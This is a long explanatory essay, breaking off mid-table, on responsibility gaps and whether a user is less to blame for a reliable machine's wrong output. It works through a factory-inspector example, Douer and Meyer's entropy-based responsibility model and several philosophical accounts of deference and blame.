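# Responsibility gaps and reliable machines: when a user may be justified in not feeling responsible

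## What is a responsibility gap, and what does it take to be responsible?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine's output does harm and no one meets the conditions for being responsible for it. The name comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which concerned machines that learn. Writers now apply it to automated vehicles, weapons, diagnostic software and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission at each one). A closely related argument holds that a user's responsibility for a machine's output should fall as the machine becomes more reliable, so a user who let a wrong output stand may have done nothing wrong and may be right not to feel responsible. "User" here means whoever receives the output and can accept it, reject it or stop the machine. The machine's maker and the organisation that deploys it have their own responsibilities.

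*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment in which students played a factory inspector who accepts or rejects parts with the help of a machine. Each part was a rectangle on a screen. Defective parts were taller on average, but the two ranges overlapped, so nobody could sort them perfectly by eye. Four parts in ten were defective, far more than a real factory could tolerate. The machine showed a red light for a part it classed as defective and a green light for one it classed as good. One machine caught 87% of the defective parts and wrongly flagged 13% of the good ones. A weaker machine caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%. The less accurate group of students could tell the two kinds of part apart as well as the weaker machine could, so an inspector like them, working alone and using the best cut-off,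 would match its figures.

Now the machine gives a green light to a defective part. The inspector accepts the part, and it fails in use and injures someone. This harm is more serious than in the laboratory, where the worst a student could do was lose two points. Is the inspector responsible?

### Five senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" has at least five meanings, and what it takes to be responsible depends on which one is meant. People often switch between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

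Porter and colleagues count something as causally responsible for an outcome if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for that outcome. This is a yes-or-no test, and it is easy to meet. The inspector's decision meets it, since a rejected part never leaves the factory, and so does the work of whoever made the faulty part. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask instead how much a person contributed. By that measure, an inspector who accepts whatever gets a green light has very little responsibility, because her presence hardly changes which parts get through. When people say that a user's responsibility shrinks, they mean responsibility in this graded sense.

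Neither version implies fault. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues sensibly reply that without it nobody can work out how a harm came about.

The inspector's role also gives her a duty to keep defective parts from going out. Douer and Meyer describe three ways a person can have a duty but very little power to fulfil it. Her employer may assign her the task without the authority to stop the line. She may have the authority, but the machine's workings may be too opaque for her to use it well. Or she may have full authority and still barely change the odds of a defective part going out, because of chance in the machine and its surroundings. Porter and colleagues add that a role is fair only if it is clear, suited to the context, feasible, and free of conflict with the person's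 other duties. A duty to catch every defect the machine misses is not feasible for an inspector who misses three in ten on her own.

Blameworthiness takes more than a role. The inspector must have fallen short of a duty, and she must have no excuse.

Answerability is milder. The injured person asks the inspector why she accepted that part, and she owes a reply. "The light was green, and a green light is nearly always right" might be a good reply, in which case she is not to blame. The scope of answerability is disputed. Porter and colleagues hold that someone who lacked control, or could not have foreseen the harm, is excused even from answering. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a strict version in which a person who had the chance to take precautions before setting an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault.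 That description fits the factory manager who installed the machine better than the inspector who found it on her bench.

Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and a person or company can be liable without being to blame. Negligence requires that someone caused the harm by breaching a duty of care. Strict product liability doesn't require a breach, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. The factory may therefore owe the injured person money even if nobody there deserves blame.

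### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame set two conditions. The person must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what it would lead to. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) splits control in two, influence over the outcome and freedom to choose, and so counts three.)

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes a stricter and a looser form of each condition. For a charge of intent, control means a free and voluntary choice, and knowledge means actual awareness of the facts. For a charge of negligence, control means having caused the damage, and knowledge means grasping what was reasonably foreseeable. The inspector didn't know that this part was defective, so a charge of intent fails. Negligence is harder to dismiss. The machine's green light is right 91%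 of the time, so about one in eleven green-lit parts is defective. She could foresee that some bad parts would get past her, though not which ones. Whether she was negligent depends on whether she took the care her job required, which the two conditions alone don't settle.

A machine can reduce people's control over a task even while they remain involved in it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and software greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable,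 even though they had made better decisions than the others in the earlier rounds. Felt responsibility didn't differ between the groups with two, four and six options.

These are reports of feelings, and feelings can be mistaken, but the pattern fits the conditions for responsibility. People in the one-option group could in principle refuse the action offered, but refusing would not save the drone, so they had no real choice. An inspector is in roughly the same position if she has a Reject button but her employer counts every override against her.

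Knowledge erodes differently, because the inspector sees a green light but not the calculation behind it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives real cases of this. In one, American judges considered risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the algorithm, which was partly a trade secret, produced them. In another, from 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains expected too much of the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system. They thought it gave the crew information that they themselves lacked, so they let the cruiser's identification stand.

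### When nobody qualifies

Even if the inspector has an excuse, someone else may meet the conditions for responsibility, such as the manager who bought a machine knowing that it misses 13% of defects, or the engineer who set its threshold. There is a responsibility gap only if no one meets them. The machine itself can't be responsible, at least on the view that Porter and colleagues call standard, because it is not a moral agent.

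Matthias describes the rule that used to settle such cases. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for the results; if it doesn't, the maker is. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This rule works less well for the inspector's machine. A machine sold as catching 87% of defects is working to specification when it misses one of the rest, so the rule makes the operator responsible for every miss, even though he may be unable to spot it. Matthias himself was worried about learning machines, whose behaviour neither maker nor operator can predict, and he thought the gap unavoidable for a society that keeps using them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an AI agent may keep running after its owner has died, or behind anonymous shell companies, which makes it hard to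 say who the operator is.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in blame.

| Gap | What goes missing | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who is a fitting target of blame for the harm | The inspector, the manager and the machine's maker each have a valid excuse |
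| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | The injured person asks why the part got through, and the inspector can only point to the green light |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | The inspector works for a state safety agency, and a private contractor refuses to disclose how the machine sorts parts |
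| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to meet one's duty to prevent harm | The inspector no longer looks at the parts, and the engineer thinks safety is another department's business |

Active responsibility is the odd one out, because it concerns what people ought to do before anything goes wrong. It can fail because they don't see the obligation, or because they see it perfectly well and lack the training or the backbone to act on it. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but can't resist pressure from their superiors.)

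One of these gaps can exist without the others. A machine that printed out its measurements for each part would let the inspector explain herself, but it would do little to settle who is to blame. None of these gaps requires a machine that learns. Bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before such machines existed, through what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a result and it is hard to blame any one of them for it. The classic computing case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The investigators found it hard to place the blame on a single person.

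Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable. They worry about the practical effects, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to get compensation. The argument about reliable machines is also mainly about culpability, so even if it succeeds completely, the inspector could still owe somebody an explanation.

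### What "reliable" means

Reliability is how often a machine's output is correct on a stated kind of case, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because machines that make different errors can have the same accuracy. In the factory, 400 of 1,000 parts are defective. The machine misses 52 of those and flags 78 of the 600 good ones, so it is right about 870 parts, or 87%. A machine that missed 130 defective parts and flagged no good ones would also be 87% accurate, as would one that caught every defect but flagged 130 good parts.

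These machines' errors have different consequences. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, a correct decision earned one point, rejecting a good part lost one, and accepting a defective part lost two. An inspector who always followed the lights would score 688 points with the original machine, 610 with the one that only misses defects, and 740 with the one that only raises false alarms. If a missed defect can maim someone, a two-point penalty is far too small and the real difference is much larger. Matthias mentions a lung cancer detection system whose designers accepted more false alarms to make false all-clears highly improbable, because false alarms bring patients distress and expense but no immediate danger to life.

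But false alarms tend to lead to misses. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which were unrelated to patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose.

The words "on a stated kind of case" matter as well, because what the inspector can reasonably conclude from the machine's lights depends heavily on how common defects are. If the machine were moved to a better factory, where one part in a hundred is defective, it would still catch 87% of defects and flag 13% of good parts. But a green light would now be right more than 99.8% of the time, and a red light would be wrong about 94% of the time.

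### Approving and stopping

The students had to click Accept or Reject for every part. This is called a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which nothing happens until the user approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the machine acts by itself while the user watches and can intervene by overriding an output or stopping the machine. In the factory, that would be a conveyor carrying green-lit parts straight to packing, with a stop button beside it.

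The difference matters for blame. When the approving inspector passes a bad part, her action contributes to the harm. The watching inspector contributes by failing to press the button, so blaming her requires showing that she had reason to press it at that moment and enough time to do so. Often the time is too short. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, which they consider unfeasible.

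It would be a mistake to conclude that approval always carries more weight. A user defers when she acts on a machine's output because the machine gave it, without settling the question herself, and an inspector can defer a thousand times a day while her clicks record a thousand decisions. With AI agents the trouble goes deeper. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour: sorting messages, drafting routine replies, declining requests. If she approves each action, she loses the time that the agent was supposed to save. If she only reviews the overall pattern every so often, the review is too coarse to keep the agent to her commitments. They would have her write down rules in advance instead, including the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. (Matthias ran into the same difficulty in 2004. Having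 an expert check every cancer diagnosis is no solution, he noted, for a machine meant for places that have no expert.)

### Three claims

The argument about reliable machines combines three claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

The first view is that the more reliable a machine is compared with its user, the less responsible the user is for its output. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, come close to this when they write that users of a far superior system "may correctly feel they contribute little" to its performance. They also warn that managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes even when those users rightly trusted the machine. However, they measure causal responsibility, and drawing conclusions about blame from it requires a further step.

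The second claim is that a responsibility gap appears when there is no one people can fairly hold to account. Reducing the inspector's responsibility doesn't automatically increase the manager's or the maker's.

According to the third, at some point it is reasonable not to intervene. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose judging an action by the information the person had at the time. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Since many such warnings are false, the case raises the question of whether people should always have to resign when they ignored a warning and things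 went badly. The inspector, by contrast, received no warning from her machine and failed to doubt it. Its green light is right 91% of the time, while she sorts 69% of parts correctly by eye. On those numbers, accepting the part looks reasonable, though the answer could change depending on how serious a missed defect would be or whether the part had a visible crack.

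## Why would a user's responsibility shrink as the machine gets better?

There are two ways of getting from a better machine to a less responsible user, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The contribution route starts from how much difference the user makes:

1. The better the machine is compared with its user, the less the user's own judgement changes the outcome.
2. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her judgement contributed to it.
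3. So the better the machine, the less responsible the user is for the outcome.

The justification route starts from how a careful person would behave:

1. The better the machine is compared with its user, the more often a careful person in the user's place would defer to it.
2. Someone who does what a careful person would do is not at fault, even if things go badly.
3. So the better the machine, the more often a user who let a wrong output stand is not at fault.

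The contribution route leads to a conclusion about causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer treat as a matter of degree, and the justification route leads to one about blameworthiness. The inspector's contribution can shrink gradually towards zero, but her blame for a particular bad part doesn't, because a careful inspector either would have accepted that part or wouldn't have. A better machine changes how often a careful inspector would have accepted the bad part.

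A user can have a lot of one kind of responsibility and little or none of the other. Suppose the machine breaks down and the inspector sorts by eye for a day. Every decision is hers, but because good and defective parts overlap in height, she will pass some bad ones however hard she tries. Nobody should blame her for those. Now suppose she has a nearly perfect machine and has followed its lights for months. A part arrives with a green light and a crack that anyone could see, and she accepts it because she can't be bothered to reach for the other button. She is plainly to blame for that part, even though her judgement has contributed almost nothing in all those months.

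### Moor and Kuflik

The justification route owes much to Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). Moor thought that people should test how well a computer makes decisions, as they would with a person. Where decisions are clearly right or wrong, the computer's record is nearly all the evidence they need. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Moor also rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override.

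Moor did not conclude that people would become less responsible. He thought a computer could be causally responsible for its decisions, but not morally or legally responsible. People therefore have a continuing duty to ask what the computer is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why it is better to use the computer than a person. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

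Twenty years later Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, asked how much people could hand over to computers without acting irresponsibly. He compared them to a patient who follows a good doctor's advice. She keeps her own judgement, because she would stop following the advice if the doctor turned up drunk or rambled incoherently. Kuflik distinguished a general licence to override a computer from a licence to override it only in recognisable emergencies. A pilot shouldn't take over from an autopilot more reliable than he is just because he is bored or thinks he could save 5% on fuel, but he should if the plane is flying into the side of a mountain.

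Kuflik accepted that in rare cases even the emergency override might do more harm than good. But he argued that people can never give up "background oversight", which means reviewing the machine's performance from time to time and withdrawing it if it no longer does what they installed it to do. He doubted that Moor really disagreed, because Moor mentioned a continuing duty, and Kuflik was probably right.

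Kuflik assigned background oversight to people who are qualified to assess the system and entitled to give it the work. In the factory, that sounds more like the manager than the inspector, though the inspector still has to notice obvious signs of failure. Kuflik's example of someone who didn't is a technician working with the Therac-25. When a patient who had received a fatal overdose cried out in pain, the technician reportedly denied that the machine could have burned him.

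### Does responsibility follow contribution?

The idea that responsibility follows contribution has some appeal, but people often deserve blame for failing at jobs that earn them little credit. If the machine does all the useful sorting, the inspector deserves little credit for the factory's low defect rate, and it seems unfair to blame her while denying her that credit. Yet a lifeguard at a quiet pool may go a whole summer without making a difference, and get no thanks for the absence of drownings, and still be to blame if he is asleep when a child goes under.

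One problem is that Douer and Meyer measure contribution as a share of a fixed total, so the user's share shrinks as the machine's grows. Blame doesn't have a fixed total. If two inspectors each sign off a part without looking at it, neither's blame is halved because the other was also at fault. Porter (2021) defends a view of this kind in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, arguing that the person who uses the system and the people who designed and approved it can all be responsible for the same harm.

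How much a user's judgement changes the outcome can also differ from how much it could. An inspector who accepts every part the machine green-lights changes nothing, although her Reject button works. Her contribution is small because she follows a policy of accepting, and it is equally small whether she adopted that policy out of good sense or laziness. If she really couldn't affect the outcome, her lack of control would excuse her. Since she can, she needs to justify deferring to the machine by showing that it was reasonable.

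### Better than whom, and at what?

A careful person doesn't defer to a machine because it is good. She defers because it is better than she is. The inspector sorts 69% of parts correctly by eye and her machine sorts 87% correctly. If her mistakes and the machine's are unrelated, they will disagree about roughly 360 parts in every thousand, and the machine will be right about 270 of those, or three in four. With a machine that was right 97% of the time, it would be right in 94% of their disagreements. With the weaker machine from Douer and Meyer's experiment, which was no better than she is, it would be right in half. And if a veteran who sorts 95% correctly took her place, the original machine would be right in only about a quarter of the disagreements, so a policy of always deferring to it would be careless. (When to override a particular output also depends on what each kind of mistake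 costs.)

The comparison between machine and human reliability has to be about the kind of case at hand. Kuflik pointed out that a computer can be more reliable than people overall without being more reliable in every situation that people can recognise. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* similarly holds that, in most circumstances, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" in the relevant domain or subdomain.

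Users often can't tell which kind of case they are dealing with. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal that she can't see. An AI system with a high advertised success rate looks at a photograph and reports that the animal is probably a dog. But every picture of a wolf that the system learned from had snow on the ground, and it uses the snow to recognise wolves. It may do very well on similar pictures but classify a wolf standing on grass as a dog. The advertised success rate is accurate, but it doesn't tell her how reliable the system is for this animal.

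Reliability can also vary by place and over time. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses medical systems whose patient populations change, or whose makers update them in ways doctors can't follow. The paper rejects, for now, the simple rule that when a doctor and a system disagree, the doctor should go with whichever is more reliable.

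Current AI models raise a further problem, because even the best can fail on one version of a question and succeed on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

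A model that made errors at random on 3% of questions would get four in a row right about 89% of the time, so the top models' drop is close to what random errors would produce. Random errors give the user no warning, so it is reasonable to accept any one answer but risky to accept a long series. Twenty answers in a row, each 97% likely to be right, will all be right only about 54% of the time. But the errors weren't entirely random, since Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of them involved visual perception. A user who knows that has less excuse for trusting a model's count of mugs based on its overall score.

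To be justified, the user has to know that the machine is reliable, or at least be in a position to know. Justification depends on what a careful person would do with the evidence available to her, so even an excellent machine gives her none if she has no reason to think it is excellent. Moor held that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. Contribution doesn't depend on such evidence, since an inspector who follows an untested machine contributes just as little as one who follows a tested machine.

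### The choice to rely on the machine

Even if nobody could have expected the user to catch the error, she may have chosen to use the machine. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame for the crash because he could have chosen not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to an earlier choice.

Porter applies the idea to autonomous systems. In one example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. Striped shadows delay the car's sensors. The car signals her to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and it hits and injures the child. On Porter's account, the harm is attributable to Jacinta because she handed the driving over to the car, even though she had no control when it mattered. This makes her open to moral judgement, though not necessarily to blame.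 She is to blame if she was negligent in handing over the driving, or if doing so served no purpose good enough to justify the risk to other people.

So tracing does not defeat the justification route, but it does mean that the user must have been justified at two points. Jacinta must have been reasonable both in choosing to let the car drive and in trusting it at the moment of the crash. If she had good evidence that it was a safer driver than she was, she passes both tests. She would fail the first if she had ignored a recall notice or switched the system on in conditions its makers said were unsuitable. The inspector only has to pass the second, because she didn't choose the machine. A doctor who consults an AI model on her own initiative is closer to Jacinta.

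Asking what purpose the choice served also raises the question of whether the job had to be done at all, which comparing the user with the machine can hide. Jacinta was going to the supermarket anyway, so letting a safer driver take her there reduced the danger to children on the way. In another of Porter's examples, however, an army's autonomous missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory, and the debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water. The missile may have been better at choosing its target than a soldier would have been, but that would be a poor defence if neither was good enough to justify firing at all.

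Long reliance on a machine can also change how the user's judgment compares with the machine's. Kuflik warned that people who rely on computers may lose touch with the experience that went into programming them. An inspector who has stopped looking at parts may get worse at judging them, until deferring to the machine is her best option. Deferring is then reasonable, but only because of a decline that she, or whoever arranged her work, might have prevented.

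### When the question is a moral one

Machines have a track record only where someone can check the answers. A factory can cut a part open or wait to see whether it fails. Moor contrasted clear standards of this kind with fuzzy ones, such as those a professor uses to grade essays. He thought that where standards are fuzzy, people should judge a computer partly by the reasons it can give. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its recommendations. In an early trial, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. But the experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, so the 75% measures how often they agreed with MYCIN and may not measure how often it was right.

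The difficulty gets worse when values are involved. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe they are putting safety first. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle which group is right, and it is hard to say what evidence could show that a machine was reliable at deciding this.

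Moor's own solution was to let computers make many decisions, but never decide what people's basic goals and values should be. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this limit is impossible to keep, because values are already intertwined with the decisions that computers make. The inspector's machine is an example of this. Its designer had to trade misses against false alarms, and that balance depends on how bad it is to injure a customer compared with scrapping a good part. When the inspector defers to the green light, she is relying on the designer's judgment about that balance as well as on the machine's measurement.

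It can still be reasonable for her to defer, but the machine's record supports her only on the factual question of whether parts are defective. She can't use the 87% figure to explain why the factory lets through so many dangerous parts.

### Who stands behind the green light?

The inspector can't see how the machine reaches its verdicts, but philosophers who call themselves computational reliabilists think its record is enough to justify her in believing them. They build on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma apply this to medical AI. If an algorithm for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, they argue, doctors are justified in believing that its doses are right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma judge reliability from tests against known solutions and experimental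 data, how well the results hold up when the algorithm's assumptions change, its history of successes and failures, and expert opinion. They don't think a second program that explains the first could replace this evidence, because someone would then have to show that the explanations were reliable.

Sparrow and Flenady disagree in *The Testimony Gap* (2025). Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, which means committing to defend it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this means leaving, hasn't asserted it. Since a machine can't be responsible for anything, it can't assert anything either, so its outputs don't justify belief or action until a person vouches for them. Usually someone, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has already done so, and we think we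 are relying on the machine when we are relying on them.

The best reply for reliabilists comes from one of Brandom's own examples. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. It doesn't understand the words, but Brandom grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the parrot is reliable. We use thermometers in the same way. A green light that is right 91% of the time seems a good reason to believe that a part is sound, whether or not the light asserts anything.

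Sparrow and Flenady can accept the inference and still ask who is responsible for making it. A listener who relies on the parrot has to answer for that herself, since she can't blame the parrot if it is wrong. The 91% figure also depends on whoever tested the machine, chose the test parts and decided that they were enough like the factory's. If the injured person demands to know why the inspector believed the light, the machine's output is at best an excuse. To justify her belief, the inspector would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable, and unless she tested it herself, those reasons depend on other people's work.

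The two sides are closer than they first appear. Sparrow and Flenady concede that someone with a record of sound judgement may not need a full explanation of how the machine works if they have observed its reliability over time. Durán and Jongsma include expert opinion among their signs of reliability. They insist that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, since a doctor still has to weigh the risks and the patient's values. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says a machine's reliability gives its user "defeasible reasons", which further evidence can outweigh. A visible crack in a green-lit part is such evidence.

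The reliabilists seem right that the belief is reasonable because of the record, but Sparrow and Flenady's point matters more for responsibility. An inspector whose machine has passed independent tests can refer the injured person to whoever did the testing. If someone asks an AI model a kind of question nobody has tested it on, because it has seemed right before, she is vouching for it herself. If the answer is wrong, she has to defend her own judgement that the model was reliable.

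Their view also implies that whenever a user is justified in deferring to a machine, at least one person can fairly be asked for reasons, because the user is justified only if somebody has vouched for the machine. That person may have been careful too, so it is still possible that nobody is to blame.

### The argument that survives

The contribution route fails as an argument about blame. The justification route survives, with narrower premises:

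1. On a factual question, a careful person defers to a machine that is more reliable than she is on that kind of case and good enough for the job to go ahead at all, provided that competent people stand behind its record and she has no sign that it has failed.
2. Someone who defers in those conditions, and who was not careless in coming to rely on the machine, is not at fault if the output is wrong.
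3. Better machines, properly tested, meet those conditions more often. So as machines improve, users are less often at fault for the wrong outputs they let stand.

An inspector who accepts an ordinary-looking part because the light is green meets these conditions, as long as the machine's figures come from tests on parts like hers and the factory has reasonably judged that 87% is good enough for how the parts will be used. She doesn't meet them if she knows that the factory changed suppliers last month and that nobody has tested the machine since.

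## How can a user's share in a decision be measured?

Suppose a colleague in another room receives a list of the lights the inspector saw today and has to guess what she did with each part. He will guess right every time if she always follows the lights, but the list won't help him if she ignores them. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model uses this idea to define a user's share as the part of the variation in decisions that the machine's output does not account for. This definition makes precise the claim that users contribute less as machines improve.

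### Entropy

The model measures variation by entropy, an idea from the mathematical theory of information that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a result, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that everyone knows in advance has an entropy of zero. The formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible result. The logarithm turns a probability into an amount of surprise. A result with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, a result with a probability of 1/4 carries two, and so on. Entropy is the average surprise. An inspector who rejects half of all parts is as hard to predict as a coin. One who rejects a single part in a hundred is easy to predict, and the entropy of her choices is only 0.08 bits.

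Let X be the user's choice and Y the machine's classification. H(X|Y), which people read as "the entropy of X given Y", is the uncertainty about her choice that remains for someone who knows what the machine said. Her share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

User's share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0% if the lights settle what she will do, and 100% if they tell the colleague nothing about it.

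### A worked example

Say the machine flags 40 parts in 100, and the inspector departs from it 5% of the time whichever light she sees. She rejects 38 of the flagged parts and accepts 2. Of the other 60, she accepts 57 and rejects 3. Altogether she rejects 41 parts and accepts 59, so for someone who can't see the lights the uncertainty about her choice is

H(X) = −0.41 log₂ 0.41 − 0.59 log₂ 0.59 = 0.5274 + 0.4491 = 0.9765 bits

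Someone who can see the light only has to wonder whether this is one of the 5%:

H(X|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.2161 + 0.0703 = 0.2864 bits

Dividing 0.2864 by 0.9765 gives a share of about 29%. (If she departed from red and green lights at different rates, the second sum would need doing once for each colour, and H(X|Y) would be the average of the two, weighted by how often each light comes on.)

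If she disagrees with the machine 20% of the time instead, she rejects 44 parts. H(X) is then 0.9896 bits, H(X|Y) is 0.7219 bits, and her share is about 73%.

Subtracting the entropy of the light, H(Y), from the joint entropy of the light and the choice, H(X,Y), also gives H(X|Y). In the first example that is 1.2573 − 0.9710, or 0.2864 again after rounding. The 2019 paper on the experiments misprints this formula, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y). In this example the error would only change the share from 29.3% to 28.8%, but it would give a share of about 1,200% for an inspector who ignored the lights and rejected one part in a hundred.

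The share climbs steeply at first:

| How often the inspector departs from the machine | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 50% | 100% |

The inspector's share is 29%, even though the inspector departs from the machine on only five parts in a hundred. Rare events are more surprising, so each departure carries 4.3 bits of surprise and each agreement only 0.07. A share of 29% therefore doesn't mean that the inspector decided 29 parts in a hundred and the machine decided the rest.

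### Telling parts apart, and where to draw the line

To predict a user's share before she starts work, Douer and Meyer must specify how a sensible user would respond to the machine's lights. They draw on signal detection theory, which uses two numbers to describe anyone or anything that sorts two overlapping kinds of case.

Detection sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of case apart. The heights of good parts form one bell curve and those of defective parts form another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If the cut-off is halfway between the peaks, an inspector classifies 69% of each kind correctly with a d′ of 1 and 87% with a d′ of 2.3. The weaker and better machines in the students' factory had these same accuracy rates.

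The response criterion (β) determines where the cut-off goes. It is a ratio: how many times more typical of defective parts than of good ones a height has to be before the inspector says "defective". The best value depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error:

β = (good parts ÷ defective parts) × (cost of misjudging a good part ÷ cost of misjudging a defective part)

In the experiment, the first ratio was 60 to 40, or 1.5. Misjudging a good part left a participant two points worse off than judging it correctly, and misjudging a defective part left them three points worse off. The best β was therefore 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, which puts the cut-off halfway.

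A light from the machine changes the first ratio. After a green light from the better machine, only about one part in eleven is defective, and the best β rises to about 7. After a red light it falls to about 1/7. So a sensible inspector uses two equally strict cut-offs, one for overruling green and one for overruling red. If her own d′ is 1, these lie 1.95 standard deviations above and below the halfway point. Few parts fall that far out, so she goes against the light on only about 15 parts in a thousand, and her share comes to 12%.

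Under the experiment's scoring, even those 15 overrides would gain her only about seven points per thousand parts, on top of the 688 she would get by always following the lights.

### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer proved that, for a sensible user whose aims match the machine's, the user's share falls as the machine's d′ rises and grows as the user's own d′ rises. The share depends mostly on the ratio between the two. Their numerical example is an autonomous weapon that sorts targets from everything else. The operator's share drops below 20% once the machine's d′ is more than double hers, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. If the machine's d′ is less than a third of hers, her share is close to 100%.

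If the user and the machine are equally poor judges, the user's share is 60% to 80%, because a poor machine adds little even to a poor judge's own impression. The share falls to between 40% and 60% when both are equally good.

Less obviously, the model predicts that a user's share rises when the machine weighs errors differently from her. A maker who is very worried about missed defects will set a low β, and the machine will flag almost everything. Its d′ may be excellent, but its red lights no longer give the inspector the information she needs, so she has to rely on her own eyes. In the weapon example, where the machine was three times as sensitive as its operator, the operator's share was under 10% when the two had similar criteria. It rose to 40% or 50% when the criteria differed more than tenfold.

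The model also gives the same share to an operator who must approve each action and to one who can only stop it, as long as both have the same information and reaction time is not counted.

### The first experiment

The 60 students in the first experiment came from Tel Aviv University. For half of them, the heights of good and defective parts overlapped heavily (d′ = 1), and for the other half less (d′ = 2.3). The "less accurate" students were less accurate because their parts were harder to tell apart, not because they were worse judges. Each student judged 100 parts with each of the two machines, and Douer and Meyer analysed only the second 50, to leave out the period when the students were still learning.

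| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Observed share | Best possible joint d′ | Observed joint d′ |
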